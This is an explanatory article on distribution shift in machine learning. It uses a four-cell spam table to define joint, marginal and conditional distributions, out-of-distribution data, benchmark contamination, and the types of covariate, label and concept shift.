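# Distribution shift split into marginal and conditional parts: how the joint distribution of features and labels separates IID from out-of-distribution data

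## Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Such a shift can make a model fail in use even if it did very well on its training data. Researchers classify shifts by which part of a probability distribution has changed. A table of four numbers can illustrate most of the probability needed to understand this classification.

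In supervised learning, a program receives examples, each made up of observed features X and a label Y, and produces a rule for predicting the labels of new cases from their features. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses the example of an underwater camera that photographs passing objects. The features are the size of the main object and the brightness of the picture, and the label is whether the picture shows a European seabass. This is a classification problem because there are only a few possible labels. Predicting a number, such as a person's height from age, gender and weight, is regression.

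### A table with four cells

Let X and Y each take only the values 0 and 1. X could record whether an email contains a link and Y whether the email is spam, though nothing in the arithmetic depends on that reading. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | P(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **X = 1** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
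| **P(Y)** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The four inner cells are the joint distribution. For example, P(0,1), the probability that X is 0 and Y is 1, equals 0.1, which means one email in ten is spam and has no link.

The outer column and row hold the marginal distributions, named for their place in the margins of the table. Each describes one variable alone and is the sum of the joint distribution over the other. The second row gives P(X=1) = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and the second column gives P(Y=1) = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

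A conditional distribution describes one variable given the value of the other. It is the row or column of the table for that value, divided by its total. Among emails with a link, the share of spam is P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Among emails without one, it is P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The columns give the share of emails that contain a link, which is P(X=1|Y=1) = 0.8 for spam and P(X=1|Y=0) = 0.2 for ordinary mail.

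For continuous features such as brightness, sums over them become integrals, and probability densities replace probabilities. The definitions otherwise stay the same.

### The product rule in both directions

Multiplying back undoes the division, and it works along the rows or down the columns:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

This is the product rule. For the cell X = 0, Y = 1, the first product is P(X=0) P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the second is also P(Y=1) P(X=0|Y=1) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

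Each product also describes a way to generate data. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* uses the first to define learning. A generator draws x from P(x), a "supervisor" returns y according to P(y|x), and a learning machine is meant to approximate the supervisor's answers. In the running example, the generator flips a fair coin to decide whether the email has a link, and the supervisor then marks it as spam with probability 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the link. The second product starts with a coin flip for spam and then adds a link with probability 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the label. Both procedures produce the same pairs at the same rates, so no amount of data from this one table could show which procedure produced them. Wong's lecture notes *Distribution shift* (2022) associate the first product with causal learning and the second with anti-causal learning, where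 the features are effects of the label. Both products are mathematically valid in either case, but interpreting them causally requires knowing how the data arise.

The joint table has four cells that must sum to 1, so three numbers determine it. P(X) takes one number and P(Y|X) takes two, one for each row. Any choice of these three numbers between 0 and 1 gives a valid table, so P(X) can change while P(Y|X) stays the same, and vice versa. The same holds for P(Y) and P(X|Y).

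Since the two products are equal, dividing both by P(X) gives Bayes' rule:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

In the running example, Bayes' rule gives P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8, the same as P(X=1|Y=1), because the marginals P(X=1) and P(Y=1) are equal. The two conditionals differ when the marginals do. If the rows of the table were instead 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, 0.3, then P(X=1) would be 0.4 and P(Y=1) would be 0.6. Half of the spam would contain a link (0.3/0.6), while three quarters of the emails with a link would be spam (0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75). It is easy to confuse these two conditionals, and the mistake would go unnoticed in the symmetric table because they are equal there.

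### Predictors, loss and risk

A predictor is a function h that takes features and returns a label. With one binary feature X and a binary label, there are only four predictors: always 0, always 1, X, and the opposite of X. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction, given the true label. Classification usually uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

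The risk of a predictor is its expected loss, the average over the joint distribution:

R(h) = sum over all x and y of P(x,y) × loss(h(x), y)

Under zero-one loss, as Vapnik notes, the risk is the probability of error. The predictor "Y equals X" is wrong in two cells, (0,1) and (1,0), so its risk is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and its accuracy is 80%. The two constant predictors have 50% accuracy, and predicting the opposite of X gives 20%. No predictor can beat 80% on this table, because "Y equals X" already picks the likelier label in each row. The remaining 20% error comes from noise in the relation between X and Y, and more training data would not remove it.

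The best predictor depends on the loss as well as on the table. Seldin's (2025) textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner. Suppose these costs apply to the running table, with Y = 1 meaning fire. Copying X misses a fire with probability 0.1 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1, for an expected cost of 300,200 kroner. Always predicting fire has an expected cost of 1,000 kroner. The predictor with 80% accuracy is therefore far worse than a constant one under these costs, although the distribution is the same. The examples below use zero-one loss, so that any change in accuracy comes from the distribution.

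### What IID assumes

People who train a model have a sample rather than the table, so they can compute only the average loss on that sample, called the empirical risk. The assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (IID) connects the sample to the table.

"Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same joint distribution. *Lecture notes* (2026), from a course on Gaussian processes and feature learning, gives the counterexample of a collection of cat and dog pictures that also includes some toads, which come from a different distribution. "Independent" means that knowing one example does not help predict which others will appear. Repeated copies of the same picture violate independence.

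Samples can be identically distributed without being independent, and their average may then never approach its expected value. Seldin asks students to construct 0/1 variables that show this. One answer is to flip a fair coin once and write the result down n times. Each entry is 1 with probability one half, but the average is always 0 or 1, so it is off by one half for every n. Copying also ruins a test of the predictor "Y equals X". If we draw one email from the table and copy it a thousand times, the measured accuracy is 100% with probability 0.8 and 0% with probability 0.2. Its expected value is still 80%, but every individual test is off by at least 20 percentage points.

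The opposite problem arises when the data are independent but not identically distributed. If a thousand emails come independently from a different table, the measured accuracy is stable, but it is the accuracy for that table. Collecting more of the same emails only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Sterkenburg applies the IID assumption to the training data and the new data together, while Wong states two conditions, that the samples are IID and that the test distribution matches the training distribution. The two versions mean the same thing, but Wong's states separately the condition that distribution shift violates.

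Researchers disagree about how realistic the IID assumption is. *Lecture notes* calls it reasonable, since it corresponds to working with a clean and well curated dataset. Sterkenburg cites the statisticians Grünwald, who thinks it may be quite realistic in some situations, and Shafer, who is more sceptical. Curators can remove toads and duplicates from a training set, but they can't control the cases that arrive once the model is in use. Using the model can also change those cases. In an example of Seldin's, a network operator predicts congestion on a link from past data and reroutes traffic accordingly, which makes the predictions false.

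### Why held-out accuracy estimates accuracy in use

The empirical risk on the training data is a poor guide to the true risk, even when the data are IID, because the learning program fits its predictor to those same examples. Seldin describes an extreme case in which a program learns to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The program trains on n random draws from 2n students and may use any mapping from numbers to answers, so it can memorise every case and reach zero training error. At least half the students remain unseen, and on those it does no better than chance, so its true risk is at least one quarter.

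The remedy is to hold out some examples and choose the predictor without them. The held-out examples are then exchangeable with future ones, because any of them could have arrived after deployment without changing the predictor. The predictor errs on each one independently, with probability equal to the risk. The held-out error rate is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk, and by the law of large numbers it converges to the risk as the held-out set grows. For the predictor "Y equals X", a test on 1,000 emails has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so roughly 95 in 100 such tests would give an accuracy between 77.5% and 82.5%. With 10 emails, the standard error is about 13 points.

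This reasoning has two conditions, and people break both. The first is that the predictor must be chosen without using the held-out set. If someone tests a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network on the same held-out set and keeps whichever scores higher, that score is biased because the set was used to make the selection. Testing the chosen classifier on fresh data removes the bias. Seldin points out that calling data a "test set" does not prevent this problem, and that research groups competing on a public dataset collectively do the same thing.

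The other condition is that future cases come from the same joint distribution as the held-out ones. Collecting new data from the original source doesn't ensure this. People usually make a held-out set by splitting one collection at random, so it closely matches the training data, and a good score on it doesn't show whether later cases will match too. Seldin's example is a language model that is trained on The Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter posts. Held-out articles from the newspaper would accurately measure how well the model does on the newspaper, but not on Twitter.

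Risk is defined with respect to a distribution, so a model has a separate risk under each distribution. Sterkenburg therefore counts distribution shift as a threat to the stability of the definition of true risk. Training data come from the source distribution, P, and people use the model on data from the target distribution, Q. Data from Q are out of distribution when Q's joint table differs from P's.

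### Density ratio and support

The simplest comparison of source and target goes cell by cell. The density ratio says how many times likelier a pair is under the target than under the source:

w(x,y) = Q(x,y) / P(x,y)

If the target gives the cell X = 1, Y = 1 a probability of 0.6, where the source gives it 0.4, the ratio there is 1.5. Some other cell must then have a ratio below 1, since both tables sum to 1. The same division works for a marginal distribution, with Q(x)/P(x) for the features alone. (Notation varies: Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, writes P for the source and Q for the target, as here, while Wong has the letters the other way round.)

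The ratio is useful because it converts an average over the source into an average over the target. Multiplying and dividing by P(x,y) inside the risk gives

R under Q = sum of Q(x,y) × loss = sum of P(x,y) × w(x,y) × loss

so someone who holds only source examples can compute a target risk by weighting each one. A source email in the cell with ratio 1.5 counts as one and a half emails. The density ratio therefore also goes by the name of importance weight. As *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) puts the point, learning under distribution shift reduces to estimating this unknown ratio from finite samples. That is a real reduction, but the estimation can be hard, since it needs some information about the target.

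The method also requires the source's support, the set of values to which it gives positive probability, to include the target's support. In the running example, the source's support is all four cells, so the ratio is finite for any target confined to those cells. If the target also included a third feature value, X = 2, with probability 0.1, the source would give that value probability 0 and the ratio would be 0.1/0. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, treats the weight at such a point as infinite.

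Tasche rules the case out by assuming that anything with probability zero under the source also has probability zero under the target, and concedes that the assumption is rather strong. It can fail in ordinary situations. *Environment and Distribution Shift* mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups where the face filled the whole image. The training set had no such pictures, and reweighting the pictures it did have could not have made up for their absence.

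## Why a difference in joint distributions defines out-of-distribution data

New data are out of distribution (OOD) when the target's joint distribution differs from the source's:

P(X,Y) ≠ Q(X,Y)

In the running example, the new data are out of distribution if at least one of the four cells has a different probability under the target, so its density ratio is not 1. If all four probabilities are unchanged, the new data are in distribution.

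The definition goes back to a 2006 workshop on learning when training and test inputs have different distributions, which its organisers turned into a book, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). The book gave the name "dataset shift" to any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Its example is a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the spam may have changed. Storkey's opening chapter adds the example of a camera company that wants to sell its pattern recognition software for use on other cameras. It also distinguishes dataset shift, which usually involves only two closely related environments, from transfer learning, the wider study of how to carry over information from many earlier environments.

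In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers had been studying the same problem under many names, including "concept drift", "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points". They complained that the inconsistency made the literature hard to search, and recommended "dataset shift" for every case in which the training and test joint distributions differ. Surveys of OOD generalisation, the study of how to keep models accurate under such differences, use the same criterion to separate in-distribution from OOD data. These include *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025).

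### What equal joint distributions guarantee

A predictor's risk is the sum, over all cells, of probability times loss, so it depends on the data only through the joint distribution. If source and target have the same joint distribution, every predictor has the same risk under both, whatever the loss function.

Conversely, if every predictor has the same risk under P and Q for every loss, then the two tables are identical. For any cell X = a and Y = b, let the predictor output 1 when X = a and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be 1 when the prediction is 1 and the label is b, and 0 otherwise. The predictor's risk is P(a,b) under P and Q(a,b) under Q, so equal risks mean that P(a,b) = Q(a,b). (For continuous features, small regions take the place of cells.) A definition that compared less than the joint distribution would therefore miss some changes in risk.

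The converse fails if accuracy is the only measure. Consider this target:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Q(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| **X = 1** | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| **Q(Y)** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All four predictors have the same accuracy here as under the source: 50% for the two constant ones, 80% for "Y equals X" and 20% for its opposite. But "Y equals X" now produces more misses and fewer false alarms. With the fire-alarm costs from the previous section, its expected cost rises from 300,200 to 450,100 kroner.

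How much the risk can change depends on how far apart the tables are. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

TV(P,Q) = ½ × sum over all x and y of |Q(x,y) − P(x,y)|

For any loss between 0 and 1, the risk under Q differs from the risk under P by at most this distance. The difference in risk is the sum of (Q(x,y) − P(x,y)) × loss over all cells. This sum is largest when the loss is 1 in every cell whose probability has gone up and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals the total of the increases. Because both tables sum to 1, the total increase equals the total decrease, so each is half the sum of the absolute differences. The same reasoning applied to the decreases limits how far the risk can fall.

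Each cell in the table above differs from the source by 0.05, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1. A predictor's accuracy can therefore differ by at most 10 percentage points between them, and in this case every predictor is equally accurate on both.

### Why the marginals are not enough

Now swap the association between links and spam:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Q(X) |
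|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **X = 1** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Q(Y)** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Perhaps spammers have learned to leave links out, while ordinary senders have started to add them. Half of the emails still contain a link and half are still spam, so both marginals are unchanged, and an operator who tracked only those two shares would not notice the shift. But the predictor "Y equals X" is now right 20% of the time instead of 80%. The total variation distance is 0.6, so this 60-point drop in accuracy is the largest the bound allows.

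Some researchers nevertheless define OOD data by the features alone. In *Explanation Shift* (2023), a new dataset is out of distribution if its P(X) differs from that of the training data. The new data in that paper have no labels, so only P(X) can be compared. Under this definition, the swapped emails count as in distribution, although the predictor gets four out of five of them wrong. Only P(Y|X) changed, which makes this a concept shift.

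### What the definition leaves open

Accuracy need not fall on out-of-distribution data. Tamang and colleagues' claim that a model trained by minimising its empirical risk will perform poorly on such data is too strong; Yu and colleagues write only that it may fail severely. Accuracy can even improve, as when the target distribution gives probability 0.5 to each of the cells (0,0) and (1,1) and zero to the other two. The joint distribution has changed, with a total variation distance of 0.2, but the rule "Y equals X" is now always right.

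The same target shows that the definition applies to populations, not single examples. Each of its emails belongs to one of the two most common cells of the source, so someone who inspected them one at a time would find nothing odd. They would need a larger sample to notice that the other two cells are missing. An ordinary email with a link is also inconclusive. Its probability is 0.1 under the source and 0.4 under the swapped table, so it is four times as likely under the swapped table but could easily have come from either. A single example rules out the source only if its probability under the source is zero.

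Equality is also a very strict condition. If the probability in one cell changes from 0.4 to 0.401, the target is out of distribution. *Contextures* (2025), a work on the theory of representation learning, assumes that a model's pretraining data and the data it is later used on always have different distributions. If so, calling data OOD conveys almost nothing without the size and kind of the difference. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the definition on similar grounds. They worry that people will mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They distinguish four types (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and ask researchers to state which range of shifts their work covers.

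Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this worry in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They measured the performance of OLMo2 and OPT language models on several OOD test sets during fine-tuning, then tested whether a model that did well on one test set also did well on another, controlling for in-domain performance. They found no general pattern. Whether performance on two test sets was positively or negatively correlated depended strongly on the model.

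A graded measure is more informative than a binary split between IID and out-of-distribution data. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) sorted 44,785 benchmark problems by their distance in meaning from a model's training data. Models tuned with reinforcement learning improved on the nearest problems, but the gains shrank with distance and became losses on the farthest ones.

The definition also does not cover independence, the other half of the IID assumption. The thousand copies of one email in the previous section are useless for testing, but they are not out of distribution, because each copy follows the source distribution.

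Whether data are OOD depends on which distribution is declared the source. Suppose a company tosses a fair coin to decide whether each email it collects comes from the original table or the swapped one. The emails are then IID draws from the average of the two tables, which has 0.25 in every cell. A random split of them would show no shift, though no predictor would beat 50% accuracy. Relative to this source, emails from the original table alone are out of distribution.

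Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, a chapter of the 2009 volume, questions what it means for data to come from a distribution. Data depend on decisions about what to record. The compilers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, centred the digits and left out who wrote them and when. A distribution also seems to presuppose a stable random process, and Corfield recalls the statistician Peter Grünwald asking whether Tolstoy's writings could count as the output of one. Bruno de Finetti regarded probabilities as states of belief, so for him there is no true P or Q. Corfield shows that shift still makes sense on this view, because a person may regard the order of examples as irrelevant within the training set and within the test set, but not once the two are mixed.

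### Other meanings of "out of distribution"

In a narrower sense, an input is OOD if it lies outside the training support. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines OOD inputs as everything in the input space outside the in-distribution region. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to ImageNet-C, a long-standard test set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. It describes most of these corruptions as "no longer OOD" for models trained on LAION, a huge collection of web images, because LAION already contains noisy and blurred pictures. By the joint definition, ImageNet-C is still out of distribution, because all its pictures are corrupted, while only some of LAION's are. The density ratio for a blurred picture used to be infinite, but it is finite when the training set is LAION.

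Li and colleagues built a replacement with six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. They measured its distance from LAION with a score that compares image features. The score was about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also took the models' lower accuracy as a sign that the new set was further out of distribution. That is weaker evidence, because a distortion that destroys information makes pictures hard to recognise even if it is common in the training data.

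Work on OOD detection uses the term differently again. Its aim is a system that recognises inputs it should decline to classify, whereas OOD generalisation aims at correct predictions on the new data. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers in this field take "distribution" to mean the distribution of labels, so that an OOD example is one whose class was absent from training. They call this semantic shift, but they do not agree on what that is:

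- Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, require the training and test data to have no labels in common.
- *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes it as a change in P(Y), often through new categories.
- Tamang and colleagues define it as any change in P(Y|X), though one of their illustrations is a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

The swapped table counts as a semantic shift only under the formula of Tamang and colleagues, because it has the same labels in the same proportions as before.

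A new class does change the joint distribution, because it adds a column to which the source gives probability zero. The narrower meanings therefore pick out special cases of the joint definition, as three possible targets for the spam filter show:

| Meaning of OOD | Swapped table | Only emails with links | A third label, "phishing", appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joint distribution differs | yes | yes | yes |
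| P(X) differs | no | yes | only if P(X) also changes |
| Inputs lie outside the training support | no | no | only if feature values are new |
| Classes are new | no | no | yes |

### Large pretrained models

All of these definitions require a known source distribution, which large pretrained models often lack. Yu and colleagues ask how to define the shift for a model whose pretraining data may include parts of the test data. A drop in such a model's accuracy reflects the difference between the test data and all of its training data, including the pretraining data, not just the dataset it was last trained on. They call the design of a sound evaluation for these models an open problem.

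Developers also train these models in several stages and often disclose little about the data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that a single source P is therefore too coarse. They give each stage its own distribution and call an input OOD for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. A coding request in an unusual format might be in distribution for pretraining but OOD for the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. If the model fails on it, the problem is probably in how it follows instructions, not in its knowledge of programming.

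This refinement is useful, but it sets a threshold on the probability of single inputs, and the swapped spam table would pass any such test. Another option is to keep the joint definition and name a stage as the source, which gives one comparison per stage. Neither approach helps when nobody outside the company has a representative sample of the data, which Wang and colleagues note is often the case for pretraining.

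When the source distribution is unknown, OOD data can be defined as data that models have learned poorly. Lin and colleagues consider the boundary between in-distribution and OOD data "ill-defined" for models that combine vision and language, because these models work with an open-ended range of concepts rather than a fixed list of classes. Most developers also keep their training data private, so it is hard to collect examples outside it. Lin and colleagues' benchmark contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about objects that are incidental to a picture or have an unusual form. They chose the objects with the help of models that score how well an image matches a description. All ten models they tested did poorly on the benchmark overall. But selecting objects that models match badly makes lower accuracy likely, so the result is better evidence of a weakness than of a difference between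 two distributions.

Another way is to let the user decide. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and a user can turn it into a classifier by typing in a list of class names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that research on OOD detection with CLIP treats an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the listed classes. A photograph of a zebra is therefore OOD for a user who listed only cats and dogs, even if CLIP's pretraining data included thousands of zebra photographs.

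When training data are open, researchers can measure how much of a test the data already cover. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines why CLIP does well on drawings and paintings, which researchers had used as OOD tests for models trained on photographs. The paper reports that at least 7.9% of the about 200 million images in a version of LAION were such renditions. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test pictures without much effect on performance, but had left millions of other renditions in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million images, all of them natural, and it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training gives an illusion of OOD generalisation.

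Language models raise the same issue. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with open data, for "semantic duplicates" of test questions. A semantic duplicate is worded differently from the test question, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the question. They searched all of the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, and found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filtering method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

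Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. It stayed flat on a related benchmark, but this comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance there. Even when duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. Held-out questions therefore test a model on the benchmark's own distribution, which training data can cover without containing those questions.

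That rate also shows how much the meanings of OOD can differ. Suppose that items like those in a benchmark make up 4 in 10,000 of a training corpus, and that the rest of the corpus is completely unlike them. The total variation distance between corpus and benchmark is then 0.9996, where the maximum is 1, so by the joint definition the benchmark is about as far out of distribution as data can be. But its items all lie within the training support, with a benchmark-to-corpus density ratio of 2,500, and a large enough model can learn them along with the rest. For a broadly pretrained model, the bound on the change in risk is then almost useless, and covering the target distribution matters more than matching it.

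Some researchers train small models from scratch so that they know the source distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a language model on simple generated stories that should contain no typing errors, then added errors to a chosen share of the words. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) used an artificial environment to vary the task, length and format of problems separately, and found that step-by-step reasoning broke down beyond the training distribution. Such experiments establish that the test data are OOD, which is hard to do for a commercial model. However, a small model trained on a narrow source may behave very differently from one with broad pretraining.

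*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, proposes widening the target to include, for a language model in use, the user's goals, the form of the interaction and the rule for scoring answers. Goals and forms of interaction fit into the joint distribution if X records them, but the scoring rule belongs to the loss. In the fire-alarm example, changing the loss from accuracy to costs made a constant predictor better than copying X, although the table stayed the same. Counting such a change as distribution shift would give up the link between equal joint distributions and equal risk, which holds only when both risks use the same loss.

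## The two factorisations and the types of shift they define

The total variation distance measures the size of a shift but not its kind. To classify shifts, researchers ask which factor of the product rule has changed: the marginal, the conditional or both. The rule works in two directions, so the classification has two rows:

| Factorisation | Only the marginal changes | Only the conditional changes | Both change |
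|---|---|---|---|
| P(X) times Y given X | covariate shift | pure concept shift | no settled name |
| P(Y) times X given Y | label shift | conditional shift | generalised target shift |

The row for P(Y) follows *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), except that the 2013 paper calls label shift "target shift". Every shift can be classified in both rows. For example, the swapped table from the previous section is a pure concept shift in the row for P(X) and a conditional shift in the row for P(Y).

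### An example of each type

In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature.) Suppose half the respondents to a survey about a dating app are under 30, compared with a fifth of the population. If 60% of people under 30 and 20% of older people use the app, then 40% of the respondents are users, compared with 28% of the population. A model that predicts use from age would still give the right probability for each age group, since only the mix of ages differs. This holds only if the young respondents are typical of young people. If most of them were students, P(Y|X) could also differ. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) created a similar shift by removing some of the older patients from the training data of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care.

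In a label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. The usual example is a disease that becomes more common. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) explains that during an outbreak, the disease produces the same symptoms as before, but a larger share of the people with those symptoms have it. A classifier trained before the outbreak will therefore underestimate their risk. The older name, prior probability shift, comes from Bayesian statistics, where the "prior" P(Y) is the probability of a label before anyone looks at the features.

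In a pure concept shift, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. Suppose a health authority lowers the blood-pressure reading at which doctors diagnose hypertension from 140 to 130. Nobody's blood pressure changes, but everyone with a reading from 130 to 139 now gets a different label. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) calls this annotation shift and gives the example of an international project in which some health centres use different grading scales or less experienced annotators.

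The two factors can also change together. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, describes a spam filter trained on emails from 2020. By 2023 the emails look different, and people may have changed their minds about what counts as spam. Raschka calls this domain shift, but notes that other writers use that term for concept shift.

Data from a new hospital can differ in several ways at once. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* compares three sets of patients. At Duke University, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in the iCAD dataset. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older.

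Features and labels alone are sometimes not enough to identify the cause of a shift. For example, a new scanner and a new group of patients can both change P(X), but they need different remedies. Castro and colleagues therefore add a third variable for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. A change in the distribution of anatomy among patients is a population shift, while a change in how the scanner turns anatomy into an image is an acquisition shift.

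### Conflicting definitions

The confusion over names that Moreno-Torres and colleagues criticised extends to the individual types of shift. Most of the definitions of covariate shift they collected said that P(X) changes, and several added that P(Y|X) stays the same. But one paper said that covariate shift occurs when P(Y|X) changes, which is close to the opposite. Another gave two definitions, one that allowed any difference between training and test data and one that required P(Y|X) to be the same in both. Storkey and Sugiyama's *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* also applies the term to any difference between the training and test distributions. Storkey later adopted the narrow sense, in which P(Y|X) stays the same, in the opening chapter of the 2009 volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues.

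Some sources still define label shift incorrectly. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it correctly in the body of their paper, with P(X|Y) fixed, but their conclusion has P(Y|X) fixed. The same error appears in Raschka and in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025). If P(Y|X) is fixed, P(Y) can change only because P(X) does, so the shift they describe is a covariate shift.

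Raschka's own example does not fit the faulty definition. A spam filter is trained on a set that is half spam and then used on real mail that is only 10% spam. In the running example, if P(Y|X) stayed fixed, the share of spam could not fall below 20%, because that is the rate among emails without a link. If P(X|Y) stayed fixed instead, any share of spam would be possible.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives another definition of label shift, in which the distribution of the features stays the same and that of the labels changes. P(Y|X) must then have changed, so this is a concept shift. The difference matters in practice because a common correction for label shift weights each training example by Q(y)/P(y), which equals the true density ratio only when P(X|Y) stays the same.

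### The causal rule

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also tied each type of shift to a direction of cause and effect. In some problems the features determine the label (X → Y). Their example is credit card fraud, where a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In others the label determines the features (Y → X), as when a disease causes symptoms. They restricted covariate shift to X → Y problems and label shift to Y → X problems. They defined concept shift as a change in the distribution of the effect given the cause, while the distribution of the cause stays the same. If a disease starts to produce new symptoms, P(X|Y) changes, so they would call this a concept shift, whereas in the grid above it is a conditional shift.

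They took the idea from Storkey, who defined both types in terms of a causal model. Storkey's example of covariate shift is a model that uses a person's recent smoking habits to predict whether they will have lung cancer in five years. A public smoking ban changes the habits of the population, but it doesn't change the risk of a person whose habits stay the same (Storkey sets passive smoking aside). The editors' preface to the same volume defines covariate shift by the two distributions, without mentioning causes.

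Later writers have mostly followed the preface. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which studies models of what students know, defines covariate shift, label shift and concept drift only by which part of the joint distribution changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) and Raschka also leave out the causal rule. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses only marginals and conditionals and explicitly allows for hidden common causes and noisy labels.

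Some teaching material still uses the rule. The Imperial College London tutorial *Covariate Shift* describes covariate shift as the case where X causes Y. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents the rule only as advice, saying that label shift is a reasonable assumption if one believes that Y causes X. It adds that if the features determine the label with certainty, a change in P(Y) can leave P(Y|X) unchanged, so the formulas for covariate shift and label shift can both hold even though Y causes X.

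The purely probabilistic definitions have the advantage that anyone with the source and target tables can check them. The causal rule requires facts about the world that no table contains, but it helps predict which factor is likely to stay the same next time, which can't be determined from the tables alone.

### Independent causal mechanisms

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the argument for expecting one factor to stay the same when the other changes. Let C be a cause and E its effect. They call P(E|C) the mechanism that turns the cause into the effect, and they assume that it is independent of P(C). This independence is between the two distributions, not between the variables C and E. Knowing P(C) gives no information about P(E|C), and a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

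They consider the assumption plausible for a mechanism of nature that "does not care what we feed into it". Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. The basic machinery may be the same across species even though the genetic sequences differ. A model that predicts splicing from the sequence could therefore work on a new species.

The factors of the reverse factorisation, P(E) P(C|E), are not independent in this way. Both depend on the cause's distribution, P(C), and the mechanism, P(E|C), because P(E) is the sum of P(c) P(E|c) over all values c of the cause, and P(C|E) follows from the same two distributions by Bayes' rule. If either P(C) or P(E|C) changes, both P(E) and P(C|E) will usually change.

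With handwritten digits, for example, the label causes the image, because a person intends to write a 7 and then draws it. The way people draw a 7 doesn't depend on how often they need one. But a classifier estimates the probability that an ambiguous stroke is a 7 rather than a 1, which does depend on how common the two digits are.

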